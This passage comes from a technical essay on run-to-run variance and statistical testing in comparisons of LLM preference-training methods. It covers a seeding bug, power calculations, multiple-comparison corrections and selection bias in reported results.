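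- Data order affects every method. The program shuffles the examples and updates the model after each small batch, so every update starts from wherever the earlier ones left the model. The size of the updates also changes. Li raised the learning rate over the first 10% of training and then lowered it gradually, so a pair near the end moves the model less than the same pair would have done earlier.
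- Sampled answers vary only in online training. Two runs can give the model the same prompt and get different answers to learn from.
- New weights matter when a method adds parts to the SFT model. PPO's value network, the output layer of a reward model and the small matrices that LoRA adds may all start from random numbers. Dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each update, has a similar effect.
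- Computer arithmetic can differ slightly between runs, because computers round after each addition. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds back to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 leaves it there. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. A GPU may add thousands of numbers in an order that changes from run to run.
- Retraining the reward model changes what PPO or best-of-N optimizes, even if the new reward model is equally accurate, as Eisenstein and colleagues found.
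- The choice of checkpoint adds luck of its own. If researchers keep the checkpoint with the best validation score, chance differences on the validation questions help to decide which model they report.

A repeated experiment usually varies only some of the sources of randomness in training. If a study trains one reward model and repeats only the PPO stage, the spread in its results leaves out the variation between reward models. DPO learns directly from the preference pairs, so repeating DPO repeats all of its learning from preferences. Comparing the two spreads would make PPO look steadier than it is.

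### Why online training can amplify early differences

Two DPO runs on fixed pairs train on the same answers in a different order. In online training, the model generates the answers, so a small early difference changes what it trains on next. As a rough model, suppose each update multiplies the difference between two runs by a factor $a$. After 400 updates, the difference is $a^{400}$ times its original size, which is 53 times if $a=1.01$ and less than a fiftieth if $a=0.99$.

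Online training can amplify early differences between runs or reduce them. Suppose a model trained with GRPO solves a hard problem 10% of the time and writes four attempts, the group size Li used. There is a 34% chance that at least one attempt is correct, and a 45% chance that exactly one of two independent runs gets a correct attempt to learn from. That run becomes more likely to solve the problem next time, while the other learns nothing from the problem. The gap closes again if the second run later finds the solution too, and a good reward also corrects a model that has started to make mistakes.

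Li trained SGRPO, his best version of GRPO, three times on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. The three runs scored 57.47%, 57.92% and 58.61% on GSM8K. Of the five offline methods he repeated at that size, only IPO varied less.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger differences. The experiment used online DPO to train Gemma-2B to be harmless. The model being trained wrote several answers to each prompt, and a judge model labelled randomly chosen pairs of them. With Beaver, a safety reward model, as the judge, average accuracy on seven general benchmarks fell by a mean of 9.55 points (standard deviation 15.90). With the weaker DeBERTa judge, it fell by a mean of 12.35 points (standard deviation 14.08).

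A standard deviation larger than the average drop suggests that some runs failed badly and others hardly changed. For example, three runs with changes of −27.9, −0.4 and −0.4 points would have an average of −9.6 and a standard deviation of 15.9. Oh and colleagues attribute the spread to the collapse of individual seeds. In such cases the individual scores are much more informative than the average, which may not resemble any of the runs. Win rates alone may not reveal the problem either. Some models trained with the DeBERTa judge won over 90% of comparisons but lost more than 10 points on the benchmarks.

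Oh and colleagues also tried active preference learning, which selects prompts on which the model is uncertain and then response pairs with a large gap in implicit reward. They found standard deviations of only 0.36 and 0.84 with the same model and judges, and suggest that this selection may prevent collapse in fragile settings. That is plausible, but a few stable runs are weak evidence that a method is stable, because a training recipe that collapses one time in three would still complete three runs in a row without collapsing 30% of the time.

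### Measured spreads

Li's published standard deviations on GSM8K range from 0.2 points for IPO to 5.1 for AlphaPO, excluding a set of zeros caused by a software bug. For the offline methods that he retrained after fixing the bug, Li divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs $n$, but for SGRPO and the 20-variant sweep he divides by $n-1$. Dividing by $n$ underestimates the spread, because a few runs lie closer to their own average than to the true one. For DPO on the 3-billion-parameter model, which had two runs, dividing by $n-1$ instead raises the standard deviation from the published 2.01 points to 2.84.

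The table uses $n-1$ throughout. The last four rows come from *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test of physical reasoning from images.

| Method | Model | Test | Runs | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | GSM8K | 3 | 0.3 |
| SGRPO | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | GSM8K | 3 | 0.6 |
| SFT | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | GSM8K | 3 | 0.7 |
| DPO | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | GSM8K | 3 | 0.7 |
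| KTO | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | GSM8K | 3 | 2.2 |
| SimPO | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | GSM8K | 3 | 2.2 |
| DPO, 20-variant sweep | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | GSM8K | 5 | 2.3 |
| AlphaPO, 20-variant sweep | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | GSM8K | 5 | 5.1 |
| DPO | Qwen 2.5 3B | GSM8K | 2 | 2.8 |
| KTO | Qwen3.5 9B | CaveBench, all 1,180 questions | 2 | 1.8 |
| KTO | Qwen3.5 9B | CaveBench, 200 four-event questions | 2 | 4.6 |
| SimPO | Qwen3.5 9B | CaveBench, all 1,180 questions | 2 | 0.0 |
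| SimPO | Qwen3.5 9B | CaveBench, 200 four-event questions | 2 | 1.4 |

These estimates are rough. The standard deviation for DPO is 0.7 in one row and 2.3 in another, for the same model and test, but the two values don't conflict. If scores follow a normal distribution, the estimate of 0.7 from three runs is compatible with a true value as high as 4.7, and the estimate of 2.3 from five runs is compatible with anything from 1.4 to 6.5. The zero for SimPO comes from only two runs, so it doesn't mean that SimPO has no noise.

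Across the 20 variants in the sweep, the median standard deviation is 2.2 points. Two runs of a method with that much noise would differ by about 2.5 points on average. The noise also varies between methods: the standard deviation averages 1.3 points for the six most accurate variants and 3.4 for the six least accurate. A loss that damages the model may do more damage in some runs than in others. Using DPO's standard deviation to estimate a new method's could therefore be misleading.

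Some of these spreads are too large to come from chance on individual problems. If each of GSM8K's 1,319 problems were a separate coin toss in each run, the standard deviation of the score would be 1.4 points, and it would be smaller if the model reliably solved some problems and failed others. AlphaPO's runs must therefore differ in something that affects many problems at once, such as how often the model puts its answer in the required format. The same could be true of DPO on the 3B model, where the two runs scored 16.45% and 12.43%. These are strict scores, and the untrained 3B model usually lost marks for its format, so the two runs may differ more in formatting than in arithmetic. Li instead takes the gap as a sign that training becomes less stable at that size.

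At 1.5 billion parameters, changing the training seed can change how methods rank. With seed 123, KTO beats IPO by 1.1 points, but with seed 456, IPO beats KTO by 3.1. Using the same seed for every method doesn't seem to make comparisons more reliable. KTO and DPO both had their worst runs with seed 456, while SimPO had its best. Three seeds are too few to rule out a weak shared effect, but there is no sign that a data order that helps one method helps them all.

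### Two runs of KTO on CaveBench

In CaveBench, a model sees images from inside a simulated apparatus and has to work out which controls outside it caused the changes. Each question covers between one and six events, and the answer counts only if every event is right. Lin and colleagues first trained Qwen3.5-9B with SFT. They then trained KTO and SimPO twice each, starting from the same SFT model and using the same preference data for both runs of a method. The percentages of correct answers were:

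| Events | Questions | SFT | KTO, first run | KTO, second run | SimPO, first run | SimPO, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 78.9 | 85.3 | 87.4 | 87.4 | 86.3 |
| 2 | 190 | 62.6 | 75.8 | 73.7 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| 3 | 200 | 47.5 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 65.0 | 66.5 |
| 4 | 200 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 41.5 | 57.0 | 55.0 |
| 5 | 200 | 21.0 | 12.5 | 19.0 | 32.0 | 33.0 |
| 6 | 200 | 20.0 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 31.5 | 32.0 |
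| All | 1,180 | 43.7 | 47.8 | 50.3 | 57.2 | 57.2 |

On four-event questions, the first KTO run is no better than SFT, while the second is 6.5 points better. On five-event questions, KTO is 8.5 points worse than SFT in one run and 2 points worse in the other. A paper with a single KTO run could therefore have reported a large benefit or none on four-event questions, and a serious or slight loss on five-event questions.

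The pooled scores differ by only 2.5 points, or 30 answers. The four-event and five-event questions each account for 13 of those answers, while the differences on one- and two-event questions cancel out. SimPO's two runs both total 675 correct answers, although they differ at five of the six lengths.

Lin and colleagues say the variation is concentrated at particular question lengths, but it may just be easier to see in small groups of questions. If each of 200 answers had an even chance of being correct, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so a gap of 6.5 would not be unusual. The gaps at four and five events also aren't independent, because those questions come from the same simulated experiments. Two runs are too few to show whether KTO is especially unstable on longer questions.

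This study does support ranking SimPO above KTO. SimPO's overall score is 6.9 points higher than that of the better KTO run, and its lead is more than 12 points at each of the three longest lengths. The comparison between SimPO and DPO is much less certain. DPO scored 56.5% in a single run, eight answers behind SimPO, and the two KTO runs differ by nearly four times that many answers.

### The data-order bug

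Li originally reported standard deviations of exactly zero for most of his offline methods. The cause was a bug in how his training framework handled seeds:

1. He started several runs of the same method with different training seeds, such as 42, 123 and 456.
2. PyTorch, the software library underneath the framework, has a component called DistributedSampler that shuffles the examples and divides them among GPUs. It has its own seed, which is 0 unless the program sets another. The framework never passed the training seed to it.
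3. Every run therefore used the same data order. Offline training of an existing model's weights involves no sampled answers and no new weights, so the training seed had nothing else to change.
4. The arithmetic was also repeatable on his hardware, so the runs made byte-for-byte identical updates and produced the same model.
5. The evaluation used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Three copies of one model gave the same answers, and DPO scored 51.18% at 1.5 billion parameters with all three seeds.

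Li had only one result for each method, so the spread of zero didn't measure how much results vary between runs, even though it made any gap between methods infinitely many standard deviations wide. After he fixed the bug, DPO scored 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%, all below the original figure, and SimPO's three new scores were also lower than its old one. The original results still count, since data order 0 is as valid as any other. Including each method's original result as a fourth run raises the standard deviation from 0.7 to 1.2 for DPO and from 2.2 to 3.0 for SimPO.

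This explanation doesn't fully account for some results. Even before the fix, IPO at 0.5 billion parameters scored 34.65% with two seeds and 34.19% with the third, a difference of six problems, so something other than data order must have varied. At 7 billion parameters, SFT, DPO and SimPO each scored the same with both seeds. LoRA normally starts some of its added weights at random, so the seed apparently didn't affect those weights either.

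In the corrected 3B results, DPO and SimPO with seed 42 have exactly the same scores as before the fix, 16.45% and 6.90%, whereas every method's score changed at 1.5B. Li may have carried over the old runs. If so, DPO's spread would still be valid, because its other run used a different data order. But 6.90% is SimPO's only score in the corrected table, so it can't support his statement that SimPO stays below the untrained 3B model whatever the seed.

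The results of the 20-variant sweep are the hardest to explain. Li attributes the identical final losses of 12 variants to the same bug. Identical models should then get identical scores under greedy decoding, as the three DPO runs did in his main comparison. Yet every variant's accuracy varies, with a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points. Perhaps he recorded the losses and accuracies from different runs, or the sweep's evaluation involved randomness. If it did, part of the spread isn't training noise. The corrected three-run results are safer to use because each score has a known seed and they contain no such contradiction.

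A researcher can easily catch this kind of bug by starting two runs with different seeds and comparing the first batch of examples or the first few loss values. If they match to the last digit, the seed isn't reaching the data. Rerunning the experiments is also affordable at this scale. Li didn't repeat his 7B runs after the correction, but two more runs each of DPO and SimPO would have taken about 23 GPU-hours, or roughly $70 at the price he gives.

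### Training seeds and decoding seeds

A paper's average over five seeds may come from a single trained model, with only the decoding seed changed. The variation between those seeds shows how much the score depends on which answers the model samples, but not how much the score would change if the training were repeated.

Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation between training runs and $\delta$ the standard deviation between repeated evaluations of one model. If researchers train a method $n$ times and evaluate each model with $k$ decoding seeds, their average score has a standard error of

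$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{n}+\frac{\delta^2}{nk}}$$

Adding decoding seeds reduces only the second term, the variation from decoding. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of $\tau=2.2$ points across training runs and $\delta=1$ point across decoding seeds. One trained model evaluated with five decoding seeds gives a standard error of 2.2 points. Five trained models with one decoding seed each give 1.1 points, for the same number of evaluations. In the first case, a standard error calculated from the five scores alone would typically be about 0.45 points, a fifth of the correct value.

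*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) proposes a preference method called RePO and compares it with DPO, IPO, KTO and others on maths problems. The main results use greedy decoding. To check reliability, the researchers also sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7 with seeds 41 to 45. This check varies only the decoding seed, so it can show whether a ranking holds when the answers are resampled, but not whether it would hold if the models were trained again. A chart elsewhere in the paper has error bars for "five random seeds", but its caption doesn't specify what kind of seeds they are.

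Decoding seeds are still worth varying, especially on small tests. AMC23, one of the benchmarks in the study, has 40 problems, so each problem is worth 2.5 points. If a model solved each problem half the time, its score would vary between decoding seeds with a standard deviation of 7.9 points, compared with 1.4 on GSM8K. Greedy decoding removes this variation from the reported results, but the score can still be high by luck, and the variation between training runs remains.

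Kim and colleagues also seem to have trained DPO more than once. They report its scores on the same two Qwen3 models in two places, first in the main comparison and then as the baseline for an experiment with extra data. RePO's scores are identical in both places, but DPO's differ:

| Model and test | DPO, main comparison | DPO, later experiment | RePO, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, GSM8K | 77.33 | 72.55 | 80.52 |
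| Qwen3 1.7B, MATH | 53.44 | 52.14 | 54.50 |
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 87.87 | 85.22 | 90.60 |
| Qwen3 4B, MATH | 56.66 | 63.70 | 65.54 |

The 4B model scores 61.20% on MATH before DPO training. DPO lowers that score in the main comparison but raises it in the later experiment. RePO's lead over DPO on MATH is 8.9 points in the main comparison and 1.8 points in the later experiment. The answers were generated with greedy decoding, so lucky sampling can't explain the difference. The two sets of DPO models may have been trained with different settings, so the difference may not be purely run-to-run noise. Even so, the size of RePO's advantage depends on which DPO model it is compared with.

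## How large must a difference be before it counts?

A gap between two scores is evidence that the methods differ only if chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large. The size required depends on the number of test prompts and training runs. It is also larger when researchers choose which gap to report from among many.

### The error from a limited set of prompts

Suppose a model would win on a share $p$ of all the prompts that people might send it. A study tests it on $n$ of them, and a different draw of prompts would give a slightly different win rate. The standard deviation of the win rate over such draws is its standard error:

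$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of draws give a win rate within 1.96 standard errors of $p$. In the comparison by Spangher and colleagues, the smaller evaluator preferred IPO's summaries to the SFT model's on 66% of 200 prompts. The standard error is 3.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 59% to 73%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many prompts.

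The same formula works for accuracy, as long as the questions are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) points out that they often aren't. MGSM, for example, has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in one language will often fail it in another. Treating the 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points for one model, while grouping each problem's translations gave 1.62. MT-Bench has the same issue on a smaller scale, because its questions come in pairs.

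Sampling several answers to each question also reduces the error, up to a point. In an example from Miller, the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Averaging four answers per question halves the variance of the score, but no number of answers can remove more than two-thirds of it, because the rest depends on which questions are in the test. For true-or-false questions of this kind, greedy decoding leaves the variance as high as it is with a single sampled answer. It removes the randomness within each question but makes the questions differ more from one another, because a question that the model gets right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right.

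### Scoring both models on the same prompts

If two models answer different prompts, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2}$$

With the larger evaluator, GRPO won 75% of the summary comparisons, and DPO, IPO and REINFORCE with a baseline each won 69%. The standard error of this six-point difference is 4.5 points. Two equally good models would differ by at least six points about 18% of the time, so we can't conclude from this table that GRPO is best on summaries. With the smaller evaluator, the top four methods are within two points of one another.

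But all the methods answered the same 200 prompts, so part of the sampling error cancels. If $r$ is the correlation between the two models' results across prompts, the standard error falls to

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

A correlation of 0.5 would lower the standard error from 4.5 points to 3.2. GRPO's lead would then be 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance.

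GRPO won on 150 prompts and DPO on 138. Only the prompts on which one won and the other lost help to separate them. Suppose there are 30 of those, with GRPO winning 21 and DPO 9. Equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only 4% of the time. If there are 60, the split is 36 to 24, and the figure rises to 16%. The published win rates are the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from the table which is closer to the truth. Spangher and colleagues could find out from verdicts they already have.

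They used a power calculation to choose 200 prompts, aiming for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. They don't report that size, but we can calculate it for two cases. With 200 prompts, a method has an 80% chance of showing a significant win over the SFT model if its true win rate is about 60%. Two methods that both win around 66% of the time are harder to separate, because without pairing, their true win rates would have to differ by 13 points.

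For 80% power at the 5% threshold, the number of prompts needed to detect a true gap $\delta$ is

$$n=\frac{7.85\,v}{\delta^2}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the difference between the two models' results on a single prompt. The 7.85 is $(1.96+0.84)^2$, with 1.96 for the threshold and 0.84 for the power. A four-point gap near a 66% win rate takes about 2,200 prompts without pairing and 1,100 with a correlation of 0.5. For a three-point gap between two models with correlated, noise-free scores, Miller calculates 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

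### More questions do not replace more runs

Miller's formulas compare two finished models. That is enough for a developer choosing which one to deploy, but the claims in papers are usually about methods, and each model is only one of many that its method could have produced.

Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation between training runs, and suppose a study trains each method $R$ times. Even with unlimited test questions, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

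$$\tau\sqrt{2/R}$$

A standard deviation of 2 points is typical of the spreads measured in repeated training on GSM8K. With that much noise, the number of runs sets these limits:

| Runs per method | Smallest observed gap that passes the 5% threshold | True gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Detecting a two-point difference therefore takes about 16 runs per method. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs, so a one-point difference takes about 63. These figures assume the researchers already know the noise level. If they have to estimate it from the same runs, they need 17 runs instead of 16, and the increase is larger for very small experiments.

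Small experiments also exaggerate the differences they find. Suppose method A is truly two points better than method B, and a study trains each three times. The result is significant only if the observed gap is at least 3.2 points, so any significant lead for A overstates the true one by at least 60%. If journals and readers focus mainly on significant results, published gains will tend to be too large even when the methods are better.

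Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) arrived at a similar number of runs using a different approach in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They studied five tasks with small models, including image classification and sentiment analysis, and varied one source of randomness at a time over 200 runs. They suggest calling A better than B only if a run of A would beat a run of B at least 75% of the time. With $\tau=2$, that corresponds to an average lead of 1.9 points. Their test needs 29 runs of each method rather than 16, mainly because they require 95% power.

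They also simulated the common practice of comparing one run with another, declaring a winner if the gap exceeded about two standard deviations, the typical size of a published improvement. This rule named a false winner around 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the improvements they considered meaningful.

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend using the same seeds for both methods, so that luck shared by the two runs cancels out when their scores are compared. This works well when a seed determines something that affects both methods alike, such as which examples go into the test set. It would do little to reduce the number of runs needed in Li's GSM8K experiments, where a seed that was good for one method was often bad for another.

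### Testing many methods at once

If all 19 variants in Li's sweep performed the same as DPO and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% threshold would be 62%. The actual chance is somewhat different because every test uses the same five DPO runs. If those runs score low by chance, all the variants look better by comparison.

Li's stricter threshold of 0.0026, known as a Bonferroni correction, guards against this. The chance of any false alarm can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, which is 19 times 0.0026, or about 5%. This limit holds even when the tests share data. The stricter threshold also makes real differences harder to detect.

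ORPO shows how high the price is. From the two methods' standard deviations over five runs each, the standard error of its lead over DPO is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60^2}{5}+\frac{2.27^2}{5}}=1.05$$

The lead of 4.1 points is 3.9 standard errors. With many runs, 3.0 standard errors would pass the corrected threshold. But five runs give a poor estimate of the noise, nearly all of which comes from DPO here, and DPO's true spread may be larger than estimated. Allowing for that raises the requirement to 5.9 standard errors, or 6.2 points. No variant in the sweep led DPO by that much.

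Intervals make the uncertainty clearer than a verdict of significant or not. The table gives the range of true differences from DPO that are compatible with each result, first for a single comparison and then corrected for all 19:

| Variant | Difference from DPO | 95% interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | +4.1 | 1.3 to 6.9 | −2.1 to 10.4 |
| DPOP | +3.9 | 0.8 to 6.9 | −1.8 to 9.5 |
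| Hinge | +0.1 | −3.3 to 3.5 | −6.3 to 6.5 |
| SimPO | −11.5 | −14.7 to −8.3 | −17.5 to −5.6 |

Only SimPO's corrected interval excludes zero. ORPO may be no better than DPO, or it may be 10 points better.

With the sweep's median standard deviation of 2.2 points, five runs per variant give about 10% power to detect a one-point effect, even at the uncorrected threshold. Li wrongly claims that they give 80% power for effects of one point or more. Reaching 80% for a one-point effect would take about 76 runs per variant, or 144 with the correction. Five runs can reliably detect an effect of roughly 4.5 points in a single comparison, or 7.5 points after the correction.

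The same correction applies when a reader scans a large table for interesting gaps. The 18 methods in Spangher and colleagues' table of win rates form 153 pairs. If we correct for all of them and ignore pairing and run-to-run noise, two methods must differ by about 16 or 17 points for the difference to count. On summaries with the larger evaluator, GRPO is that far ahead of nine methods, including PPO and KTO, but not of the other eight. We can therefore use the table to tell strong methods from weak ones on this task, but not to rank the strong ones. Run-to-run noise would raise the threshold further, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

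### When can we call two methods equal?

Li advises practitioners to use ordinary DPO because no variant was significantly better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues warn against reading a non-significant result as proof of no difference, and recommend reporting intervals instead.

To show that two methods are equal for practical purposes, researchers need an equivalence test. They first decide how small a difference would be too small to matter, say two points either way. They then calculate a 90% interval for the difference, and call the methods equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −2 and +2. This is the same as running two tests at the 5% level, one showing that the difference is below +2 and the other that it is above −2. A noisy experiment produces a wide interval and fails the test, so researchers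 can't show equivalence by running too few trials.

The hinge-loss variant averaged only 0.1 points above DPO, but even this pair fails the test for equivalence within two points, because the 90% interval for the difference runs from −2.7 to 2.9. If the two losses really are equal, and each has a standard deviation of 2.2 points across runs, about 21 runs of each would give an 80% chance of showing equivalence within two points. A one-point margin would require about 83 runs of each.

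The sweep contains some evidence that the better variants are not all equal. If the twelve variants from ORPO down to DPO were equally good, their five-run averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points by chance. The actual standard deviation is 1.4 points, and an analysis of variance, which tests all twelve averages together, gives a p-value of about 0.01. This test can detect that some variants differ without identifying which, so its result is compatible with none of the separate comparisons with DPO reaching significance. But the result makes it hard to defend Li's statement that the gains over DPO are noise.

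### The best of many configurations

Most papers report each method at its best settings, which introduces another error. Suppose a researcher tries 27 configurations that are all equally good. Their scores still vary by chance, and the highest will on average be two standard deviations above the true value. With noise of 2 points, the average bonus grows with the number of configurations as follows:

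| Configurations tried | Bonus in standard deviations | Bonus in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 1.49 | 3.0 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |

If two equally good methods each get 27 tries, their bonuses from luck are the same on average and largely cancel. But if a researcher tries 27 configurations of a new method and only three of an equally good baseline, the new method will lead by about 2.3 points on average. The bonus is smaller when the configurations really differ in quality, because the winner's place then depends more on quality and less on luck. A researcher can't tell from the winning score alone how much of it is luck.

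The grids that Spangher and colleagues list have 27 configurations for most methods but only 18 for actor-critic and IQLearn. At this noise level, that puts those two at a disadvantage of less than half a point, which is tiny compared with the gaps in the table. The number of configurations the other methods had is less certain, because several of the published best runs used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, which isn't in the stated grid. Spangher and colleagues also selected runs by reward and word overlap rather than win rate, so only part of any gain from picking a lucky run would carry over to the win rates.

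Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the pointwise losses on the 8-billion-parameter chat model with about 28 runs each, compared with seven for SimPO. If all the settings were equally good, the extra runs would give each pointwise loss an advantage of about 1.3 points over SimPO, but SimPO still won.

Selection can also happen within a single run, when researchers report the highest score reached during training instead of the final one. Agarwal and colleagues found that this had reversed a ranking on Atari 100k, a set of 26 video games. CURL, a method for learning from little data, had appeared to beat an earlier method, DER. But CURL's evaluation used the highest scores from training, and when DER was evaluated the same way, it scored far higher than CURL's published result.

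The remedy is to use the search only to choose a configuration, then retrain that configuration with new seeds and report only the new runs. Including the original winning run in the average would bring back part of the upward bias from selecting it. If that run scored 4 points too high by luck, averaging it with four new runs would still inflate the result by 0.8 points.

Testing the winning model on new prompts takes less compute, but it corrects only for the chance that the original test happened to suit that model. The model may also have won because its training happened to go well. In that case it really is better than the models its method usually produces, and testing on new prompts won't correct for that. The result is still useful to a developer who will deploy this particular model, but it misleads anyone who plans to repeat the method.

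### Can researchers afford the repeats?

The main objection to all this is that it takes too much computation. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k and found that reliable estimates of the median score required 50 to 100 runs, which they call infeasible for most research projects. On the full set of more than 50 Atari games, even five runs per game take over 1,000 days of GPU time. They therefore recommend getting more out of a few runs by reporting intervals and by averaging the middle half of the scores, which is less noisy than the median.

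Fine-tuning a small language model is much cheaper than that. At Li's speeds and his price of $3 per GPU-hour, 16 runs each of DPO and SimPO would cost about $27 at 1.5 billion parameters and $550 at 7 billion, before evaluation. His whole study cost about $705. Researchers can also save money by repeating only the comparisons that matter. For example, Li could use the sweep to choose candidates, then retrain just ORPO, DPOP and DPO with new seeds. That would leave two comparisons instead of 19, so the corrected significance threshold would be 0.025. About 23 runs of each method would give 80% power to detect a two-point gain, for roughly $60 of training.

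A large study can make room for repeat runs by trying slightly fewer configurations. Spangher and colleagues carried out more than 3,500 training runs. Running the best configuration of each of their 18 methods five more times in each of the three training set-ups would have taken 270 runs, about 8% of that total.

Ideally, researchers would also repeat the tuning, because another search might choose different settings. Bouthillier and colleagues measured the effect of skipping this step. On their tasks, 100 complete repetitions with tuning took 1,070 hours, while tuning once and repeating only the training 100 times took 21 hours. The shorter procedure worked much better when every repetition varied as many things as possible, including the data split and the data order. Varying only the initial weights was never more informative than about two complete repetitions, however many runs they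 added. For alignment methods, this suggests changing the sample of preference pairs and retraining the reward model between runs, as well as changing the seed.

The objection is strongest for models so large that a team can afford only one training run per method. Repeating the comparison on a smaller model gives a rough idea of the noise, but the noise may change with model size, and a new method may be less stable than the baseline. If the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, a single pair of runs can't support a claim about methods unless the gap is above 5.5 points. The team can still test whether one finished model beats the other. Publishing the result for every prompt would take almost no extra work and would let readers make the paired comparison themselves.
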